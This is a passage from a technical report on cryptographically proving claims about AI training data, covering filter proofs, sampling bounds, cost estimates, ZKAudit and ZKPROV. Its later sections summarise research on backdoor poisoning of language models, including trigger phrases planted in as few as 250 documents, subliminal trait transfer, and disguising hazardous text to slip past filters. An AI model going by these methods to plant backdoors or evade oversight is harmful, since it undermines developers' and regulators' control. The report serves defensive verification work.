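The trainer commits to the record and proves that

- each verdict is what F returns for that document;
- the count rises by one after a verdict of 0 and otherwise stays the same;
- each kept document stands in the training data at the place its count gives;
- the final count equals the length of the training data.

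If a trainer dropped D3 by hand, it would have to record a verdict of 1 for D3, which F does not return for that document. If the trainer added an extra document, it would have more training data than the final count allows. Apart from running F, the proof needs only additions, comparisons and hashes.

The harder problem is establishing where the raw corpus came from. A trainer could pick any billion documents it liked, add 200 million that F flags, and publish the root of the mixture as the root of its raw corpus. All four conditions would hold, even though the trainer had made its real selection earlier. The removal claim therefore tells a verifier much more if someone else, such as a web archive or a company that licenses text, published the root first. If the archive and F are both public, the verifier hardly needs a zero-knowledge proof, because it can run F on the archive and compute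 the root of what is left, as long as the trainer adds no secret random strings to the documents. The proof becomes useful when the raw corpus is private and a supplier has committed to it.

Trainers also remove duplicates, cut long documents and strip out web-page code. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) note that a complete audit must also establish that the input data is valid and that the trainer preprocessed it correctly. They suggest combining their system with vSQL, which proves the answers to database queries, and with general-purpose proofs for the preprocessing. Removing duplicates needs its own condition because F checks one document at a time, and whether a document is a duplicate depends on the rest of the list. A simpler solution for the content claim is for the trainer to commit to the documents in the form in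 which training reads them, and for the proof to run F on that form.

### Sampling documents after the commitment

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues briefly outline a method for proving content claims by sampling. They give no sample sizes, so the numbers below come from calculations for the running example.

Before training, the trainer writes down its public claims, including the hash of the filter and the largest share of documents that the filter may flag. It adds the hash of these claims to the starting commitment:

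h = H( H(specification), Root(w(0)), Root(dataset), H(claims) )

The filter's hash has to cover everything that affects a verdict: the program, the classifier's weights, the way it splits text, and the threshold. Otherwise the trainer could raise the threshold later until its data passed. Once the commitment is public,

1. the verifier draws random positions in the dataset;
2. the trainer passes the documents at those positions, with their random strings and Merkle paths, to a zero-knowledge virtual machine as secret inputs;
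3. the program inside checks each path against the dataset root, checks that the filter has the published hash, and runs the filter on each document;
4. the proof reveals how many documents the filter flagged, or only that the number stayed below an agreed limit.

The verifier knows which positions it drew but never sees the text. Because the dataset root exists before training begins, the verifier can finish this check by then, when rejecting the dataset wastes little work.

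The verifier still has to work out what the sample implies about the rest of the dataset. Let p be the share of all documents that F would flag, and p̂ the flagged share in a random sample of n documents. Hoeffding's inequality, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for this purpose, limits the chance that the sample looks better than the dataset by a margin t or more:

P(p̂ ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

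With 100,000 samples and an accepted error probability of one in a million, t = √(13.8 / 200,000), which is about 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points. So even if F flags nothing in the sample, the inequality allows up to 8.3 million flagged documents among the billion.

That is far too pessimistic, because the inequality has to hold for every p, including values near one half, where samples vary most. For rare events the verifier can use the exact binomial probability. A sample of 100,000 contains no flagged document with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to one in a million when p is 0.0138 per cent, or about 138,000 flagged documents. In the running example, the model reads that many documents in 14 training steps.

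| Flagged in a sample of 100,000 | Upper limit from Hoeffding | Upper limit from the exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83% (8.3 million documents) | 0.014% (138,000) |
| 100 | 0.93% (9.3 million) | 0.16% (1.6 million) |
| 1,000 | 1.83% (18.3 million) | 1.16% (11.6 million) |

The choice of bound also affects honest trainers. Suppose a trainer claims that F flags at most 1 per cent of its documents, and the true share is 0.5 per cent. The sample will contain about 500 flagged documents. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier can accept at most 168, so it would reject the true claim. The exact bound raises that limit to about 850.

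If the trainer ran F on all its data and deleted everything F flagged, the expected number of flagged items is zero, so the verifier can require zero. Allowing a share above zero makes sense mainly when the trainer cleaned its data with another method and F serves as an independent test.

An error probability of one in a million is acceptable only if the trainer gets a single attempt. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe a way to avoid outside randomness by deriving the random numbers from the Merkle root of the data. A trainer that drew its filter sample this way could change one document's random string to get a new root, and therefore a new sample, and repeat this until the sample contained no flagged documents. At an error probability of one in a million, this would take about a million attempts, which an ordinary computer could make within hours. A sample drawn this way needs an error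 probability closer to 2⁻¹²⁸. At that level, even if none of 100,000 sampled documents is flagged, the dataset could still contain about 887,000 flagged documents.

If the training specification has the model read some documents 50 times and others once, a small share of flagged documents could make up a large share of the reading, so the verifier should sample from the list of reads rather than the list of documents. Differences in document length cause two more problems. One "document" might be a sentence and another a whole textbook, and a filter that checks only the first 512 tokens would pass a textbook with a harmless preface, whatever the rest contained. Dividing all the text into pieces of equal length before committing to it solves both.

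The limit falls only in proportion to the sample size. To bring it down from 138,000 flagged documents to 1,000, the verifier would need 13.8 million samples without a hit. To keep the chance of missing a single flagged document to one in a million, it would have to check all but 1,000 of the billion documents. A trainer that wants to prove that no flagged documents remain might as well run the filter on every document inside the proof, and whether that is practical depends almost entirely on the filter.

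### What each kind of filter costs to prove

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate how many constraints basic operations need, but they give no costs for particular filters. The figures below are calculated from those estimates for a document of 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters of English. They assume, as the design does, that one GPU proves a million constraints per second and costs $2 an hour. They leave out opening the document under the dataset root, which takes about 1,500 constraints for the Merkle path and a few thousand more to hash the text with Poseidon, a hash function designed to need few constraints inside proofs.

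A hash blocklist flags exact copies of known documents. If the list consists of ordinary SHA-256 hashes, the proof has to compute the document's SHA-256 hash, because the hash in the dataset tree includes a secret random string and will not match any list. SHA-256 processes text in 64-byte blocks, each of which takes about 7,500 constraints, so the 32 blocks of this document take about 240,000. The proof must then show that the hash is not on the list. If the list is sorted, this requires only two Merkle paths to neighbouring entries, one below the hash and one above it.

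A pattern-matching program can find words or phrases by reading the text one character at a time and remembering how much of a pattern it has matched. To find "toxin", it needs a state for "nothing yet", one for "t", one for "to", and so on, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and character. With 256 states and 256 possible byte values, the table has 65,536 entries. The lookup tables in the June 2026 design are the same size, and one lookup there takes about 15 constraints. Reading 2,000 characters would take about 30,000 constraints, although somebody would first have to build this component. A long list of patterns needs more states and a larger table.

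A linear classifier assigns a weight to every word or token, adds up the weights of those that occur in a document, and flags the document if the total exceeds a threshold. For each token, the proof covers one weight lookup and at most one multiplication and addition. The arithmetic takes about 90 constraints per token in floating point. Including the lookups, a 512-token document takes about 54,000 constraints.

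A transformer reads words in context, so it can tell a recipe for a toxin from a news report about one, but it is vastly more expensive. Each of its weights takes part in roughly one multiplication and addition for every token. For a small transformer with 100 million weights, this gives

100,000,000 weights × 512 tokens × 90 constraints ≈ 4.6 × 10¹²

or 4.6 trillion constraints for a single document. This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism, which would add to the total. One GPU would need 53 days, at a cost of about $2,560. A sample of 100,000 documents would cost $256 million, more than twice as much as the $100 million training run on which the design's estimates are based. Yet without a proof, running this filter on all one billion documents takes only about 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as one step of a 100,000-step run at the European threshold of 10²⁵.

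For training steps, the June 2026 design avoids such totals by recomputing only 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. This shortcut is much weaker for a filter. Suppose F flags 500 of the 100,000 sampled documents, and the classifier bases each verdict on a single vector per document. To hide this, the trainer needs to falsify only 500 of the 51.2 million vectors in the last layer. A check of 4,605 random entries in that layer would miss all of them about 96 per cent of the time. The proof has to cover the whole calculation for each sampled document, or at least use a test that detects a single wrong entry.

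### Defining the filter in whole numbers

Most of the computation in the transformer's proof goes to imitating floating-point arithmetic, which a proof of a training step cannot avoid. But a filter affects the model only through its verdicts, and the trainer chooses it before processing any data. The trainer can therefore define F in integer arithmetic from the start, with whole-number weights, a fixed rounding rule and a whole-number threshold, and then run exactly this F on its documents. The proof doesn't need to approximate anything, because it performs the same calculation as the trainer's machines.

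An integer filter also protects honest trainers, because it gives the same result on every machine. In floating point, a document that scores just below the threshold on one chip may score just above it on another, so a trainer that removed every document flagged on its own GPUs could still fail a test that allows no flagged documents.

Exact arithmetic also makes Freivalds' test usable again, which detects even one wrong entry. Multiplying a 512-by-768 matrix by a 768-by-768 one takes 302 million multiplications, while checking the result with the test takes about 1.4 million. Each multiplication also needs far fewer than 90 constraints, because proof systems natively add and multiply whole numbers.

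Liang and colleagues use whole-number copies of a committed language model's weights to prove how well it predicts an auditor's texts, and their measurements give an idea of how much this reduces proving time. For a transformer with 125 million weights and an input of 512 tokens, the main operations take 15.7 seconds to prove on one A100 GPU. With the floating-point arithmetic above, a model of that size would take 67 days. The comparison is rough because Liang and colleagues added up benchmarks of individual operations on synthetic data, and they count the commitments to weights and intermediate results separately. The auditor in their protocol also knows the texts, whereas a filter proof has to hide each document and tie it to the dataset root.

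Proving time also grows slowly with model size. The 13-billion-weight model in the tests is 104 times as large as the smallest but takes only 8.3 times as long. A trainer that samples 100,000 documents could therefore use a much more capable classifier for about $7,300. In the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, more than half of the proving time goes to the softmax function, which turns the attention scores of every pair of tokens into proportions. Splitting a document into four pieces of 128 tokens would cut the number of pairs to a quarter, but the classifier would have less context.

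| Filter | Proving time per document, one GPU | 100,000 documents | One billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash blocklist | 0.24 s | $14 | $135,000 |
| Pattern matching | 0.03 s | $2 | $17,000 |
| Linear classifier | 0.05 s | $3 | $30,000 |
| Transformer, 100 million weights, floating point | 53 days | $256 million | $2.6 trillion |
| Transformer, 125 million weights, whole numbers | 15.7 s | $870 | $8.7 million |

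The last row applies the same $2 an hour to the measurements of Liang and colleagues. The other rows are calculated from estimated constraint counts, and nobody has measured any of them. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, a trainer could run any of the three simple filters on every document for under 2 per cent of a $100 million budget. Sampling is worthwhile for transformer filters, but for the simple ones it saves little and prevents the trainer from proving that nothing was flagged.

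A trainer could also combine the two by making F a broad pattern filter that picks out every document with a suspicious word, followed by a transformer that judges only those. If the patterns pick out 1 per cent of the billion documents, the transformer has to judge ten million, which costs about $87,000 and brings the whole check to a little over $100,000. However, a hazardous document without any suspicious word would never reach the transformer.

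These sums cover only the statement about the documents under the root. Linking the root to the model's weights costs extra. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect claims about data filters to need more audited training steps than claims about compute, where cheating leaves more obvious traces. They put filter claims closer to 500 full steps, at an estimated cost of about $7 million.

### ZKAudit

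ZKAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, covers both the training and the check on the data for small models. The trainer publishes commitments to its data, trains the model, and proves each training step. Anyone can later propose an audit function that takes the data and the weights as inputs, even one nobody had thought of during training. The trainer then returns the function's output with a proof, or refuses, for instance if the function would print out the dataset.

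The experiments used MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and a small recommender system trained on 900,188 film ratings. One training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds to prove, depending on the numerical precision, and about 10 milliseconds to verify. Proving a complete fine-tuning run cost as little as $282 if accuracy only had to be within one percentage point of ordinary training.

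The copyright audit comes closest to a data filter. For every image in the training set, the proof extracts features with a neural network and shows that they differ enough from those of a copyright holder's image. This cost $108 for a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. An audit that assigns every image to a demographic group and publishes summary statistics requires the same kind of computation and costs the same. Both audits check a claim about content on every image. At the same price per image, auditing one billion images would cost over $100 million.

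A censorship audit of the recommender system used sampling to estimate how high the model ranks a particular film among all the others, so that users can tell whether the operator has pushed it down. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample sizes. A margin of error of 5 percentage points required 600 samples and the proof cost $0.42, while a margin of 1 point required 14,979 samples and the proof cost $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points, which confirms that the inequality is conservative. These sample sizes allow about a 5 per cent chance that the error exceeds the margin, using a one-sided bound. Reducing that chance to one in a million at a margin of 1 point would take about 69,000 samples and cost roughly $49 at the same price per sample.

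The most expensive audit, at $8,456, compared the recommender system with a second version trained on changed inputs or settings, which required proving both training runs. In principle, this comparison could show how much a group of documents influenced a model, but only if the model is small enough to retrain.

ZKAudit also reports that classifiers trained in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as whole numbers, scored 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower on three image datasets than the same models in ordinary 32-bit floating point. Rounding every division down instead of to the nearest whole number lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by about 10 points, and by 11.3 in the worst case. A trainer that converts an existing filter to integers should therefore measure the filter's accuracy again and name the converted version in the claim.

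Unlike the June 2026 design, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which somebody plants documents to manipulate the model, because the proof shows that the trainer used the committed data, which could include planted documents.

### Proving the make-up of a dataset

Some claims concern the balance of a dataset, for example that women make up about half of the people in a medical training set. The verifier can check these claims with the same sampling, but has to limit the error in both directions. With 100,000 samples and a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the margin, this raises Hoeffding's margin slightly, to 0.85 percentage points.

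*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to check such claims. One needs no access to the training data. The verifier trains 1,000 models on datasets whose make-up it knows, then trains a classifier to recognise the make-up from the weights in a model's first layer. The trainer hands over its model, and the verifier uses the classifier to predict whether the training data met the target.

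This worked well only for extreme cases. On census records, the classifier recognised every model trained on data with no women or only women. But when the target was 50 per cent women, it accepted only 13 per cent of the models that met the target, at a setting meant to wrongly accept 5 per cent of those that did not. The rate was this low even though Duddu and colleagues counted any share from 40 to 60 per cent as meeting the target.

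A dishonest trainer could also alter the first layer slightly and retrain the rest to restore the model's accuracy. In several tests, the classifier accepted every model altered this way. After Duddu and colleagues added such models to the classifier's training, it rejected nearly all of them on two of the datasets, except in one case, where it still accepted a quarter. They conclude that this added training makes the method robust, but on the census data the improved classifier still accepted up to 35 per cent of the altered models.

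Their cryptographic method uses secure two-party computation instead of a zero-knowledge proof. The trainer splits every number x in its dataset into two parts that add up to x modulo a fixed number, each of which looks random on its own, and sends the parts to two different servers. The servers together count the records with the attribute in question, compare their proportion with the target, and retrain the model, without either seeing the data. The verifier receives the result of the comparison and the retrained model, then tests whether that model's outputs match those of the model the trainer handed over. The method makes no errors as long as the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their parts, but the verifier has to trust that they meet these conditions.

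Counting and comparing required only 0.01 GB of traffic between the servers. Repeating the training took between 18 and 35 minutes and up to 1,438 GB of traffic, even though the networks had only a few small layers. As with ZKAudit and the June 2026 design, most of the resources went into showing that the model came from the data, rather than into checking the data. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose using the classifier first and the servers only for disputed cases or random checks. A trainer that the classifier wrongly rejects can then appeal and get an exact count.

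## What does passing a filter leave unproven about the data?

The developer in the running example can prove that its filter F returns 0 for all one billion training documents even if some of them are hazardous, so a government still needs to know how often F returns 0 for a hazardous document. Every filter mistakenly removes some harmless documents, such as a school text on vaccines, and lets some hazardous ones through.

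The number of hazardous documents that survive is

survivors = N · π · m

where N is the number of documents in the raw corpus, π the share of them that are hazardous, and m the share of hazardous documents that F misses. The developer's raw corpus has 1.2 billion documents. If 0.1 per cent of them are hazardous and F misses 2 per cent of those, 24,000 hazardous documents stay in the training data, about one for every four training steps.

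| Hazardous share of the raw corpus | F misses 2% | F misses 10% | F misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (120,000 documents) | 2,400 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.1% (1.2 million) | 24,000 | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| 1% (12 million) | 240,000 | 1.2 million | 3.6 million |

The proof gives neither π nor m, and reading the training data is a poor way to find them. If 24,000 of a billion documents were hazardous, an auditor would have to read about 125,000 random documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. Developers therefore usually estimate m by counting how many documents F misses in a test collection that experts or other models have labelled as hazardous. The estimate holds only for documents that resemble those in the collection.

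Adding a second filter may help less than expected, because filters built from similar examples tend to miss the same documents. Two English keyword lists, for example, would both miss the Finnish laboratory protocol. If two filters each missed 2 per cent of hazardous documents independently, only 480 of the 1.2 million would pass both, but more would pass if the filters tended to miss the same ones.

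### What filters have achieved in practice

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of such a filter. It compares language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens with and without filtering for hazardous biology. It defines "hazardous" using WMDP, a public benchmark whose biology questions cover topics close to bioweapons without being dangerous themselves.

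Their filter has two stages. For the first, they used a language model to search 15,231 papers on the target topics for scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text. They kept 6,178 terms, including some, such as "bioinformatics", that are also common in harmless biology papers. A document that contains at least two of these terms goes on to the second stage, where a small transformer classifies the whole text. About 92 per cent of the documents never reach this stage. The full pipeline, including training the classifier, took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

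A "strong" version of the filter dropped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged, 8.4 per cent of the main training data. Many of these documents were probably harmless. With the classifier included, at a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the data, or about one in nine of the documents the keywords had flagged.

The keyword list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in the test collection, which would correspond to the 2 per cent column in the table above. But about nine in ten of those documents were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and the keywords came from papers in the same collection. The rest were web documents that the keyword list had already picked out, so it could hardly miss them. The test therefore provides little information about hazardous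 web pages that use fewer than two of the listed terms.

The effect on the trained models is better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original WMDP biology questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent in both formats.

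| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, with the classifier added in the final training phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the second format, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they still beat guessing by 9 or 10 points, roughly half of the original lead. General ability barely drops, although the keyword-only model loses 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

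The keyword-only filter is one of the few with published evidence that it works, and it is also the cheapest kind to prove. A trainer using it must be willing to lose a twelfth of its documents. The previous section's estimate for proving pattern matching was about $17,000 for one billion documents, but 6,178 terms would need a much larger table than that estimate assumed.

The AI company Anthropic obtained a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest searched for the names of dangerous substances and similar terms, and the most expensive asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's large models, to judge each document. For lack of labelled documents, they had a language model write both the hazardous and the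 harmless test texts. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96 and a much smaller fine-tuned model 0.94. (F1 combines the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

These scores predicted performance on real data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used it to review the documents the small model had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, but this check cannot detect documents the filter missed.

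Filtering with the small model alone lowered the trained model's score on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the general tests. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed only a third of the model's lead over guessing. The two projects used different models and question sets, so their results are not directly comparable, but in both, a filter with excellent test scores left a model that could still answer some of the questions.

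Even a perfect filter would leave some dangers in place. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a paper abstract that contained the answer, and the models answered well. A model that never read about a toxin in training may still be able to use a text about it that a search tool finds. (They add that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model.)

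O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic text from training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, a trainer could prove that its data contains no toxic text and still have a model that is no safer.

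### How few documents can matter

Whether 24,000 surviving documents are a problem depends on what a model can learn from them. Far fewer are enough to teach a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

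The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack was no less effective on them. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they planted examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

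Sampling is almost useless against such small numbers. If 250 of the developer's one billion documents are poisoned, a million random samples include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − 250/10⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 22%

Even then, the sample helps only if the filter recognises the document. A biology filter returns 0 for a page of gibberish, so running it on all one billion documents would not find the backdoor either.

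The commitment still helps if somebody later discovers the trigger phrase. The verifier can then ask for a proof of how many committed documents contain it. The proof covers a simple pattern search over documents that the trainer can no longer change.

The 250 poisoned documents all taught a single association between a phrase and a behaviour, while a laboratory protocol depends on many separate facts, so the result does not show that 250 protocols could teach a model to make a pathogen. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that teaching knowledge takes many more documents. They fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 papers about the removed topics, about as many documents as survive in the worked example, using each paper twice. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps. But these models were fairly small, and larger ones tend to learn more from each example.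 Nobody has published a figure for how many hazardous documents a leading model would need.

Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors that trigger simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training would survive the safety training that developers usually apply afterwards.

### Text that looks harmless

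A text filter rests on the assumption that a document's effect on a model is visible in its words. Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists mentioned no animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

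The shared starting point explains this. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other on almost any kind of text pulls its weights towards the other's and can give it traits unrelated to the text. No reader could find the owl in the numbers, and a better classifier probably couldn't either. A verifier concerned about this effect needs to know which model generated the data and what weights the training started from, and a content filter can't establish either.

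Souly and colleagues cite a related result by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used optimisation to craft training texts that make a model give a chosen response to a particular prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data, so a search for either would find nothing.

A trainer could also disguise hazardous content by rewriting it so that the filter no longer flags it but a model can still learn from it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "semantic smuggling", and it is one reason they would check more samples for filter claims than for compute claims. Checking more samples helps to catch a few documents that F would flag, but if F returns 0 for the disguised documents, no number of samples will reveal them.

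*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that fast filters cannot rule out disguise altogether in a related setting, where a filter checks users' prompts before they reach a finished model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

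The proof relies on three assumptions:

- time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long calculation, however many machines they use;
- the filter has much less computing time than the model;
- the model is one that responds to the disguised prompts, and Ball and colleagues construct such a model specially for the proof.

They concede that this model may seem contrived, but argue that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks in cryptography before.

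The theorem does not cover training data and would not easily extend to it. The model in the proof does a long calculation to recover a hidden instruction and then follows it. Training only adjusts an ordinary model's weights to predict the next piece of text, so the model would probably learn little from a document whose meaning is hidden that thoroughly. A trainer also has more time to filter documents before a run than a chatbot has to check a prompt, so the trainer could use a filter as large as the model.

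However, the cost of proof works against this advantage. The transformer filter in the previous section that cost $8.7 million to prove for a billion documents has 125 million weights, while the June 2026 design targets models with 405 billion. A filter small enough to prove will usually be much weaker than the model it protects. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any guarantee that a small filter will catch text written to get past it, though it does not show that such a filter must fail.

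### Public and secret filters

A trainer can disguise a document most easily when it has the filter. The classifier in the June 2026 design is public, so a trainer can keep rewriting a document and testing each version until one passes. The filter's measured miss rate then no longer applies, because it came from documents whose writers were not trying to avoid that filter.

The verifier could instead keep its filter secret until the data is fixed:

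1. The verifier publishes the hash of a filter G but not G itself.
2. The trainer publishes the root of its dataset.
3. The verifier reveals G, and the trainer proves how many documents G flags, either in a random sample or in the whole dataset.

The trainer cannot tailor its documents to G, and the verifier cannot swap G for a stricter filter after seeing the root. The June 2026 design handles the audit seed in a similar way. But an honest trainer could not have cleaned its data with G either, so the verifier has to tolerate some flagged documents and set the limit in advance, without knowing how many G would flag in an honest dataset. G also works only once, because after step 3 every trainer can test documents against it. A trainer may also guess roughly what G flags, since anyone building a biology filter would start from similar papers.

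The verifier could keep G secret by running it through secure computation, much as Duddu and colleagues used two servers to count records that neither could read. G could then be reused, but it would be hard to check. A trainer that failed the test could not show that G had misclassified vaccine research as weapons research. It also could not know what G was built to detect. A rival government could submit a "biology filter" that flags documents about a particular chip design, and the number of flags would reveal whether the trainer had any such documents. An independent laboratory could inspect G and publish its error rates, but both sides would then have to trust the laboratory.

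When a filter is public, anyone can measure its errors, look for bias against a language or a field of research, and propose improvements. But publishing a filter for dangerous knowledge can also help people find that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed.

A verifier could use both kinds of filter, requiring that a public one flag nothing in the whole dataset and then testing a random sample with a secret one. On the estimates in the previous section, running a whole-number transformer on 100,000 sampled documents would cost about $870. The public filter would remove most of the obvious material. The secret one would give some warning if a trainer had rewritten a large share of its documents to pass the public filter, but it would still miss a few hundred carefully chosen documents.

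### Why an imperfect filter may still be worth proving

Despite these gaps, a proof that a trainer applied a filter would improve on the current alternative, which is a statement in a company document. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, it wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, on whether AI companies filter their data like this: "who knows if they do it." O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

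A proof would make it harder to cheat. Today, a company that skips its filter saves effort and runs little risk of discovery. In the worked example, skipping the filter would leave all 1.2 million hazardous documents in the training data instead of 24,000. Under a proven filter, a trainer that wanted to keep the other 1,176,000 would have to disguise them, and the disguised versions would remain under the published root, where a better filter might find them years later. Most trainers probably don't want to do this. They are more likely to forget to run the filter on one part of the data, or to raise a threshold to save useful text, and a proof over every document would catch both.

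The proof also lets others test how well the filter works. If the trainer names a public filter by its hash, researchers can run it on documents in other languages, or on deliberately rewritten text, and report how much it misses. They couldn't do this if the trainer said only "We filtered hazardous content."

The main risk is that people will read too much into the word "proven". A minister who hears that a model's training data is "provably free of hazardous biology" may see no need for further safeguards, even though the statement is false in every cell of the table at the start of this section. A more accurate certificate would name the filter and its known errors: "Filter F flagged none of the one billion documents. In a test on scientific papers, F missed 2 per cent of the hazardous ones." The minister could then ask how F performs on web pages.

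## Can a trainer prove where its data came from and what was left out?

A trainer cannot prove a document's origin or licence from the text alone, because the same text can come from different places. Suppose the developer in the running example has two identical copies of a novel, one licensed from the publisher and one downloaded from a pirate site. Every calculation gives the same result for both. Someone therefore has to vouch for the document, and a proof can show only that they vouched for it.

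The usual way to vouch for data is a digital signature, which the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A publisher could cover its whole archive with one signature by building a Merkle tree over its texts and signing the root together with the licence terms. The trainer would then prove that each document under its own dataset root is also under a root signed with a key on a public list. The verifier would learn neither the text nor which of the listed publishers supplied it.

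This adds little to the cost. If the publisher uses a hash function suited to proofs, opening a document in both trees takes roughly 10,000 constraints. At the speed and prices assumed in the June 2026 design, this costs under $10,000 for one billion documents. But if the trainer cleans or shortens a text before training, its hash changes, and the proof must also cover that step.

A signature stays valid when someone steals the document, and a thief who copies the archive from the publisher's server also gets the signed root. The publisher can prevent this misuse by naming the licensee in the signed terms. The mathematics doesn't prevent a publisher from signing texts it doesn't own.

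### What ZKPROV binds together

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system for models that should answer from approved data, such as a hospital's patient records.

1. An authority, for example the hospital, builds a hash tree over a dataset. It signs the root together with an identifier and a description of the data (such as "cancer", "female", "age 65+"), and gives everything to the trainer.
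2. The trainer fine-tunes a base model on the dataset. For each layer j it subtracts the base weights from the new ones, ΔW(j) = W(j) − W₀(j), and commits to these differences, the base weights, the signature and the signed description.
3. From the secret random values in two of those commitments, the trainer derives a random-looking vector v(j) for each layer. It multiplies the matching entries of ΔW(j) and v(j), adds up the products, and commits to the resulting number B(j).
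4. When a user asks a question, the trainer picks the dataset whose description fits best and lets the model answer. It then hashes the committed description together with the question and the answer.

The user receives the answer with a proof that the authority signed the description, that every B(j) is correct, that the differences equal the new weights minus the base weights, and that the hash matches the question and answer.

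Namazi and colleagues leave the training steps out of their proof to save computation, so it contains no batches of documents, losses or gradients. They still claim a statistical guarantee that only training on the signed dataset could have produced the model's weights.

The checks do not support that claim. Suppose the trainer fine-tunes on posts from an internet forum instead of the hospital's records. It subtracts the base weights, computes the B(j) and attaches the hospital's signature. The proof is still valid, because the conditions on the weights hold for any weights. The trainer does not need to open the hospital's dataset, since the proof uses only the signed description. The trainer could also write the answer by hand, because the proof does not cover running the model.

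The paper's security theorem does not rule out this attack, because its formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that contain a signature on a description the authority never signed. ZKPROV therefore shows that the trainer holds a genuine signature and has attached it to some committed weights. The user must still trust the trainer's claim that those weights came from the signed dataset.

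Namazi and colleagues tested the system on a MacBook Air, with a Llama model of 8 billion weights fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. They report that generating a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and that checking it took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. These figures are doubtful. Identical times appear in a second test, which varied the number of datasets instead of layers, and a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds for a proof. The paper also reports about 10,000 constraints for a dataset with 800,000 weights, although computing the B(j) takes 800,000 multiplications. Unless the 10,000 refers to one repeated part of the proof, the test cannot have covered all the weights.

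A proof of training could supply the missing link, and Namazi and colleagues suggest adding one, such as Kaizen. The step proofs would draw their batches from the root that the hospital signed. The test run had 300 steps (800 examples in batches of 8, read three times). At the speed of VeriLoRA, the adapter system described earlier, proving all 300 steps would take one GPU 10 to 21 hours, provided the fine-tuning changed only an adapter. The proof would not cover the web text behind the base model, which no hospital signed.

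### Proving that a document is absent

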